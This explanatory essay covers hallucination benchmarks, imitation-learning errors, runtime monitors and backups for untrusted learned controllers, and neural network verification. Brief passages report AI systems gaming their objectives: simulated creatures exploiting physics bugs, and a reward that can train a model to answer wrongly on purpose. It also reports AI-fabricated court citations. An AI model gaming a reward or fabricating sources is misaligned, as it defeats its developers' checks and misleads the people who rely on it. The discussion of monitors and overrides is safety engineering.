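Newer models do better, and some newer benchmarks penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark. In 2026 the top score rose to 33 and later to 44. When the top score was 33, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right, but it ranked third with a score of 20, which implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong.

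Artificial Analysis has since revised the benchmark, so its latest figures may not be comparable. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4.2% is the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% condition excludes models that get a low rate by declining almost everything. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the older models GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that the models that abstain most on concepts that don't exist also tend to abstain more on real ones.

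A penalty of 1 is still mild, since it favours giving any answer that is 51% likely to be right. Models also make errors on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time.

### Scores that mislead robots

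Training scores also shape learned robot policies. In imitation learning, a policy scores well if its actions match a person's in the situations the demonstrations happened to include. The score doesn't depend on what the robot's own mistakes would lead to.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in each control cycle and never recovers, because no demonstration started from the resulting position. Every cycle from the first mistake onward is then bad, so the expected number of bad cycles over *T* cycles is about ε*T*²/2, compared with ε*T* if the policy recovered at once. With ε = 0.001, the drone's fifty-cycle descent has about 1.3 bad cycles on average, and a descent twice as long has about 4.9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the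 expert during training.

Errors can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, as a drone's do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable on its own. If a position error of 1 cm grew by 10% per cycle, it would reach 1.17 m after fifty cycles, and the drone would miss the safe area even though its camera had recorded the growing error throughout the descent. Measuring the result of an action therefore corrects a mistake only if the policy has learned how to respond.

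A better learning procedure cannot fully solve this problem, according to work cited in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). The paper proposes having the robot commit to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that explore more than the ideal path. For the drone, a pilot could deliberately drift off course and steer back, so that the recordings include recoveries.

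A policy can instead practise in a simulator, where it encounters its own mistakes and crashes do no damage. But it learns the simulator's physics, including its faults. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases of simulated creatures that gained free energy from errors in the physics software. If the drone's simulator left out the turbulent air near the ground, training might favour a fast final drop that would tip over a real drone.

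*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared policies on matching tests in simulation and on a real robot arm. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Real success on the bin tasks was low mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

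Real success rates can exceed simulated ones, so the paper's recommendation to treat simulated rates as an upper bound doesn't always hold. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the policy π0 stacked dishes in 100% of real attempts and 34% of simulated ones. Comparisons between policies were more dependable in both studies, although *SimFoundry* compared only three policies on that task. A simulator can therefore help engineers choose between two landing policies, but it can't confirm that either fails less than once in 1,000 landings, because even a gap of 9 percentage points between simulated and real success rates is 90 times that limit.

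### What physical feedback leaves out

Real landings would remove the simulation gap, but they provide little information about rare failures. If a drone crashes once in 1,000 landings, the other 999 count as successes, including any that were only 5 cm inside the safe area.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described where this can lead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's boosters, and the design made no allowance for damage from hot gas. From 1981, some boosters came back with eroded rings. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained and came to accept erosion as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986, after 24 missions had returned safely, Challenger took off in colder weather than any previous shuttle launch. A booster joint leaked, and all seven people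 on board died.

Engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against the launch the night before, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan nevertheless rejects the explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules. In her account, people followed the normal procedures at each step. Engineers had examined the damage, but every safe return seemed to confirm that it was tolerable. Satellite navigation engineers guard against mistaking safe outcomes for evidence of safety by using the Stanford diagram, which also shows error bounds that failed without causing harm.

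Everyday experience can also lead to too little caution. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had plenty of evidence from rear-end collisions about the harm caused by needless braking, but hardly any about the harm caused by braking too late.

Even an accident leads to a corrected design only if an institution acts on it. Insulating foam had hit shuttles on many flights before a piece broke Columbia's wing in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The accident board saw the same pattern of flying with a known problem in Challenger's history. The 737 MAX stayed in service after the Lion Air crash until a second crash less than five months later.

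Liability can fall on someone other than the company that could fix the fault. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company settled with the victim's family. The car's human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Users of text systems can be in a similar position. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one case, lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases faced more than $110,000 in sanctions. These sanctions give lawyers a reason to check citations but put only indirect pressure on the model's developer. The rise in cases may partly reflect wider use of AI, but sanctions have not stopped the problem.

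### Putting the penalty into training

Developers can also penalise confident errors during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to state a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the stated confidence is 0.9, but only −0.01 if it is 0.1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right.

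A penalty without an upper limit can train a model to give wrong answers deliberately. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows without bound as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1, an answer with an honest confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero has a higher reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this reward and another with the ordinary reward for right answers. The training task involved combining facts from several paragraphs.

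| | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The calibration error on the other tasks was 0.40 before either kind of training, so the ordinary reward had made it worse. The new reward almost eliminated the error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it only halved the error, and the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

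Training can also reward abstaining directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Robots can learn from their own real trials. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence had a policy attempt household and factory tasks. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took control to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these attempts to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. The policy then trained on all its attempts, with each action labelled by whether it had improved the predicted outcome. When the policy ran on the robot, it was asked for actions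 with the "improved" label.

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding the real trials more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the starting policy often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

This is both physical feedback and a training score. The cameras recorded a badly folded shirt, but a person had to judge it a failure and put the shirt back for the next attempt. The method also needs failures to learn from, which do little damage with laundry but can do a lot with aircraft. A failure rate of 3% is 30 times the drone's limit. Success rates also don't show how serious the failures are. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, points out that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness and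 that some kinds of failure are critical. In the box-assembly task, most of the failures Amin and colleagues saw were attempts that ran out of time.

### Which mechanisms need a body

A system needs an independent measurement to check the result of its action, but it does not need a body. A language model that writes a program can run it against tests, and the results don't depend on how confident the model was. There is no such check when a model states a birthday, or when a drone's only position measurement contains a constant error.

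Developers can choose *k* so that training penalises a crash more than an abort, but they have to know how much harm an error will do. The drone's designer can estimate this in advance because every landing risks the same kinds of loss, but a chatbot's developer can't know whether a question about a lift's maximum load will come from a quiz player or from someone about to overload the lift. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, but concede that users rarely say how sure an answer has to be. Calibrated confidence would let users set their own threshold. An average calibration error of 0.21 is acceptable for a quiz, but too large for a decision that requires 99.9% confidence.

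Investigation and liability depend on laws and institutions, which could cover text systems too. In one respect, a language model is easier to investigate than an aircraft, because its developer can run the same input through the same model thousands of times. But its errors can be harder to notice. People will notice a drone on a garage roof, and they can trace it to its maker by its serial number. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about a medicine may never connect the answer with the harm, so the error may never lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

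## Limiting a learned controller with a monitor and a backup

Even after two rounds of practice, the laundry-folding policy failed 3% of the time. An aircraft whose learned controller failed that often would need something else to keep it from crashing. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the machine while it runs, and a trusted backup overrides the untrusted controller before it can cause an accident. Unlike the alarms for robot arms, the monitor checks a stated limit, such as a minimum height, regardless of how well the task is going.

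Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the main advantage of this approach is that the monitor checks the machine's state and the controller's commands, regardless of how the controller arrived at them. A manufacturer can therefore retrain the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using the approach alongside checks made before deployment, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

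### The last height for a safe climb

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, verified backup, and a switch gives control to one or the other. In the invented drone, a learned controller could fly the whole descent, and the backup could be a short program that climbs at full thrust.

The monitor has to switch control while the backup can still save the machine. Suppose the drone is sinking at 2 metres per second, the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect a problem and switch, and the backup climb accelerates the drone upwards at 2 m/s². The drone sinks 0.6 m before the backup takes over and another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m before it stops sinking, for a total of 1.6 m. If the altitude estimate could be up to 1.5 m too high, detection and switching must begin at an estimated height of at least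 3.1 m.

The monitor must therefore determine at 3.1 m whether the drone may land. For example, if the camera network and a radio beacon disagree about the pad's position, the drone climbs. The rest of the descent takes about a second and a half, and a warning during that time may come too late. A slower descent lowers the decision height. At 0.5 metres per second, the drone would lose only 0.21 m, and the decision could wait until 1.7 m, nearly all of which is an allowance for altitude error.

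The states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its limits form the recoverable set. For the drone, with height *z*, sinking speed *v*, delay τ, upward acceleration *a* and altitude error *e*, the condition is

*z* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no command can prevent the collision. For machines with many moving parts, the recoverable set is often too hard to describe in advance. The software can instead simulate the backup from the current state, several times a second, and check that it leads to a state known to be safe.

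### Why the monitor needs its own inputs

If the altitude estimate is 3 m too high, the monitor triggers the climb at an estimated 3.1 m, when the drone is actually 0.1 m above the ground. The drone hits the ground a twentieth of a second later, even though the switch and the backup both worked as designed. If the learned controller uses the same estimate, one error both causes the dangerous descent and delays the climb, which makes it a common-cause failure, like rain on three identical lidars.

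The monitor should therefore measure height with a different kind of sensor. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA's preliminary recommendations for civil aviation, Brat and Pai (2023) say that conditions that make the main function fail must not also disable the monitor or the backup, and that the monitor must confirm that its inputs are valid. The industry standard ASTM F3269 (2021 edition) similarly requires a component that supplies the monitor with assured data. It also requires the backup's output to be available when the backup is selected, and exactly one source to be in control at any time.

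The two documents differ on how much checking the untrusted controller needs. According to Brat and Pai, the ASTM standard promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional development checks. Brat and Pai recommend keeping those checks as a second defence against hazardous interactions between the controller and the rest of the aircraft. The standard also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function. Brat and Pai reply, in effect, that designers need the traditional checks to find out whether a function is badly designed.

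Darren Cofer and colleagues applied the standard's 2017 edition to a camera-guided aircraft in 2020. A neural network steered the aircraft along a taxiway while several different monitors checked it. The aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects. A later design for taxiing always keeps a fallback plan that doesn't use the camera network. Its monitor uses conformal prediction to detect when the network's errors exceed what the planner can tolerate. Taxiing suits such designs because an aircraft on the ground can brake to a stop without knowing exactly where it is.

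### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the learned controller's commands entirely. A safety filter changes each command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function *B*, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

d*B*/d*t* ≥ −γ*B*

where γ is a positive constant. *B* may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it must shrink, so it never becomes negative.

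Suppose the drone is not allowed to land and must stay above the ground. Ignoring delay and altitude error, it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop sinking, so *B* = *z* − *v*²/4. With an upward acceleration *u*, *B* changes at the rate *v*(*u*/2 − 1). At a sinking speed of 2 metres per second and with γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes *u* ≥ 2 − *B*.

| Height | *B* | Least upward acceleration allowed |
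|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 | −1 m/s² (the drone may sink faster) |
| 3 m | 2 | 0 (it may keep sinking steadily) |
| 2 m | 1 | 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | 2 m/s² (full thrust) |

If the learned controller commands a steady descent at a height of 2 m, the filter raises the commanded acceleration from 0 to 1 m/s². If the controller commands 1.5 m/s², the filter does not change it. A Simplex switch with no delay would do nothing until the height reached 1 m, then command full thrust. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. It still depends on the height estimate, so an error of 3 m in *z* causes an error of 3 in *B*.

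Filters can also enforce several limits at once, but the limits may conflict. If a drone must accelerate upward at 1 m/s² or more to avoid the ground, and at 0.5 m/s² or less to avoid another drone overhead, no command satisfies both limits. In *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), Hobbs said that combining different safety systems was one of the biggest challenges in the field.

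### The F-16 ground-collision system

The best evidence from regular service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor was shouting a third order to recover over the radio when Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been diving, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

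Auto GCAS predicts collisions with the ground by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the system waits until the last moment to act. The pilot can override it. Test pilots have flown an F-35 at low level through West Virginia to confirm that its version gave no false collision warnings.

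As of June 2023, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving 13 people and 12 aircraft (Castrejon). The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of deaths in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These make up 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The count of saves is stronger evidence than the estimate, but it omits needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. The developers' tests included a series of flights at Edwards Air Force Base with about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

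Other air forces want the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military asked the US Air Force to speed up its installation, and new software for it has been in testing since July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit its F-16s with a system that takes control if the pilot passes out (Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, 2 December 2026).

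Learned controllers fly with a related safeguard on the X-62A VISTA, a US test aircraft. A monitor limits the experimental software to a narrower range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can manage, and a human pilot takes over if the software leaves that range (Castrejon). The test pilot expects to intervene, which is a big advantage over the crew of Air France 447. A delivery drone with no pilot would need a different backup.

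### Proving that the switch comes in time

NASA researchers have used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the switching logic itself. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, allow for a monitor that checks the machine only at intervals of up to τ seconds. Engineers who use the framework must prove three things about their own machine:

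- The machine starts within its safety limit, and either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition holds.
- While the untrusted controller runs, the machine stays within the limit, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the machine within the limit for as long as it runs.

The framework then guarantees that the combined system is safe. The untrusted controller can be any kind of neural network, as long as engineers can state limits on what it can make the machine do, such as a top speed. The guarantee doesn't depend on proofs about the network itself.

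One of their examples would apply to two delivery drones meeting head-on in a street. The backup moves one drone sideways with acceleration *A*, and the drones must always be more than *D* apart, either along the street or across it. The untrusted controller may stay in charge while the distance between them is greater than

*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*))

where *V* is the top speed of each drone. The square root is the time needed to move *D* metres sideways. With *D* = 5 m, *A* = 2.5 m/s² and *V* = 10 metres per second, that takes 2 seconds. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must switch at 47 m, and one that checks every half-second must switch at 55 m. The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the 2 seconds of the sideways move.

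A proof of this kind holds only if its assumptions are true. If the measured distance between the drones is 10 m too long, the switch happens when they are actually 37 m apart, which is too late even for a monitor with no delay. Slagel and colleagues also do not address the difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system.

### Taking over too early

A cautious monitor can stop a controller that was about to succeed. Because the drone allows 1.5 m for altitude error, it aborts some landings that it could have completed, or aborted safely lower down. A better altimeter or a stronger backup would reduce these needless interventions. If the drone could accelerate upwards at 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it would lose 1.1 m of altitude instead of 1.6 m and could wait until 2.6 m to decide whether to abort.

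Another remedy is to time the switch to the backup more carefully. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery and leaves the controller's commands unchanged until a single switch. The method chooses when to switch by weighing how recoverable the machine would be, how much better the recovery would be than continuing with the controller, and how abruptly the command would change. It would interfere less often than a filter that keeps correcting commands near a boundary.

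In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated spacecraft. The controller could adapt to faults in the actuators, the devices that turn the craft. Within the range of faults covered in training, it recovered from 97.8% of those in which an actuator worked in the wrong direction. But a safety shield that put the craft into a safe mode and kept it there could suppress even a capable controller.

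Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline calibrated by conformal prediction. Engineers record how long successful recoveries take and set a deadline that, for example, at least 95% of new successful recoveries should meet. A shield that waits for the deadline would give the controller time to adapt and still catch a controller that failed to adapt. With a deadline and a rule that accounts for the adaptation, the controller kept control 94.5% of the time, and the shield caught failures to recover.

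This works only if the machine can safely wait, as a spacecraft turning slowly in empty space often can but a drone 3 m above the ground cannot. The deadline also applies only to faults like the recorded ones. A retrained controller that Shojaei tested on faults beyond its training range recovered from only 57 to 67% of them.

Neural Simplex reduces interventions by improving the controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes this version of Simplex, in which Phan and colleagues combined a neural network with a verified backup. When the network outputs a dangerous command, the backup takes over, and the software retrains the network on the episode before returning control to it. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining made the controllers safer without greatly reducing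 their performance. The backup remains necessary because a retrained network can still make mistakes.

### Switching back and forth

Returning control to the learned controller is also risky. Suppose the monitor does this as soon as the drone climbs above 3.1 m. If the learned controller is still wrong about the pad, it descends again, the backup climbs again, and the two could alternate until the battery is empty. Rapid alternation can also make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Safety filters have a similar problem called chattering, in which the command jumps back and forth near the boundary.

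The simplest protection is to use different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The drone might switch to the backup at 3.1 m but return to the learned controller only above 8 m. Slagel and colleagues have verified a version of their framework in which the untrusted controller resumes only after the machine satisfies the monitor's original condition again. In the two-drone example, that happens once the drones have passed each other and are more than *D* apart.

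A minimum time in the backup mode also helps. *Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (2023) studies a controller that learns the behaviour of a linear system while running it. If the system strays too far, a known stable backup takes over for a fixed minimum time. The paper proves that the system remains stable under this switching and that the backup takes over only a finite number of times. This result relies on a linear system and on learning that converges to the right answer. A drone that keeps mistaking snow for the edge of the pad isn't learning between attempts, so its software should also limit the number of landing attempts and then divert to another site.

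### States with no safe backup

Brat and Pai recommend that the backup be safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. This requirement is hard to meet because a strong downdraught, for instance, can exceed the drone's climbing power. Verification also limits Simplex, since the monitor must intervene wherever engineers have not proved that the backup works, even if it would work there.

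In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backups instead of one. During operation, the software calculates which states each backup can recover from in the present conditions. It can then choose the most suitable backup and switch between backups during a recovery. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the method also protected it from a controller trained by imitation. For the drone, one backup might climb straight up, while another might first move sideways out of the air flowing down from a roof. The drone must then correctly recognise which conditions it is in.

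Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need a verified backup. In each cycle, the software calculates where the learned controller's next command would take the machine, and the backup proposes a series of commands from that point. If a check shows that the whole series keeps the machine safe, the software stores it and allows the learned controller's command. If the check fails, the machine carries out the series stored in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check.

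The backup can therefore be another neural network. In one case study, a system using neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The checks must finish within each cycle and require an accurate model of how the machine moves. The machine must also start with a safe plan. Black-Box Simplex can keep the drone from flying into a state with no escape, but it can't rescue the drone if a sudden gust pushes it into one.

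Drones that abort at the same time can also endanger one another. Distributed Simplex gives each machine its own monitor and derives the group's safety from their separate guarantees. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* notes that protecting a group is substantially harder than protecting one machine, because engineers must reason about how the machines interact.

### Hazards the monitor cannot sense

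A monitor that measures only height would not have prevented an Amazon drone from clipping a cable in Texas. For hazards that no simple measurement captures, researchers train safety filters on camera images. Each filter uses a world model, a network that compresses images into a set of numbers and predicts how each action will change those numbers. A second network calculates how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If a proposed action would bring the robot too close to failure, the filter substitutes a safer one.

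The world model can be confidently wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The model's training images never showed the car entering one forbidden area. The model predicted that a car entering that area would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have let it drive in.

The UNISafe method adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next set of numbers. If the networks' predictions differ too much, UNISafe treats the situation as a failure to avoid, even if the world model predicts that nothing will go wrong. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block stayed on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

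| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the actions. The last row shows why UNISafe tries to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Counting both prevented slightly more failures but left 28% of the tasks unfinished. On a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of movements that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known hazards did.

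A failure rate of 20% is far too high for a machine that could hurt someone. UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not on how many hazards it misses. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar situation and that nothing new disturbs it after that.

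Some filters adjust their threshold during operation, but like adaptive conformal bounds, they do so only after an error. None of these filters can respond to a hazard that doesn't show up in their inputs. If a cable is too thin for the drone's camera to resolve, the image looks like any other picture of a backyard, and nothing in it would make the networks' outputs differ. The operator would have to add a sensor that can detect cables, or keep the drone away from places that might have them.

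## Proving properties of a neural network controller

NASA's framework for verified switching relies on a stated limit on what the untrusted network can make the machine do. Engineers can sometimes prove such a limit by analysing the network itself. For the invented drone, they might want to prove that the learned controller never commands a descent faster than 0.5 metres per second when the measured height is below 3 metres. Testing a million combinations of height and speed could still miss one where the controller commands a faster descent, whereas a proof covers every combination in the range.

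To define a property of a network *f*, engineers specify a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. The property holds if *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means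 the aircraft can stay on course.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, were the first to prove properties of these networks. Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If engineers knew which units had positive inputs, they could replace the network with linear formulas. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by considering both cases for a unit only when it had to. Settling about 10% of the units often determined all the others.

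Reluplex took about 11 hours in total to prove that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft straight ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

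A counterexample can also mean that engineers chose the wrong property. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

### A small network by hand

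Suppose a network with two ReLUs computes the command

*u* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*)

for *x* between 0 and 1, and engineers want to prove that *u* never exceeds 1.6. In fact *u* is always 1, because both terms grow at the same rate.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound *u*. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *u* lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. The value 2 would require *x* to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second, and the method doesn't account for both terms containing the same *x*.

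Splitting the range in two tightens the bound. For *x* between 0 and 0.5, the first term lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *u* lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same result, so *u* never exceeds 1.5, and therefore never exceeds 1.6.

Most leading verifiers use this method, called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound on the output over the whole input set. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the set and computes a bound for each part, then keeps splitting only the parts whose bounds still fail. It also tests individual inputs to look for counterexamples. If the limit had been 0.9, *x* = 0.5 would have been a counterexample, because it gives *u* = 1.

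Splitting takes a lot of computation when the margin is small. With *n* equal parts, the upper bound in the example is 1 + 1/*n*, so proving a limit of 1.01 takes 100 parts. If a network had five inputs and each needed 100 parts, there would be 10 billion combinations to check. The best verifiers therefore use bounds written in terms of *x*. Since ReLU(*x*) is never less than *x*, *u* is at most (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1, which gives the exact upper limit without any splitting. For large networks, they also tend to split on whether a ReLU's input is positive rather than on the network's inputs, because a network that takes an image can have thousands of inputs.

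### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Both verifiers and a third, PyRAT, solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

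The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small photograph | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

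The tiny sentence classifiers account for nearly a third of the problems and raise the verifier's overall success rate from 91% to 94%. But a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The verifier proved every property of the largest network but none of the properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, most of which had counterexamples.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it may then be less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the set, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was 57.2% and the proved share was 35.5%. An ordinary network that Zamyatin and colleagues tested on photographs of ten kinds of object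 was 94.1% accurate.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

A proof is unreliable if the verifier has a bug. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished program, accounted for 955 of these 1,135 errors because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one error.

Mistaken proofs are more dangerous than invalid counterexamples because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The correct answer to most problems is unknown, so the competition organisers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a verifier called ACT reported 200 proofs, while no other verifier reported more than 123. ACT may have used a better method for these networks, but the competition rules provide no way to confirm that.

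*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on neural networks trained to have known counterexamples that are hard to find. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Those two share a software library, whose developers used the benchmark to fix a bug. Engineers who compare the two programs' answers could therefore miss an error that the library causes in both, which is a common-cause failure. The organisers of the neural network verification competition hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

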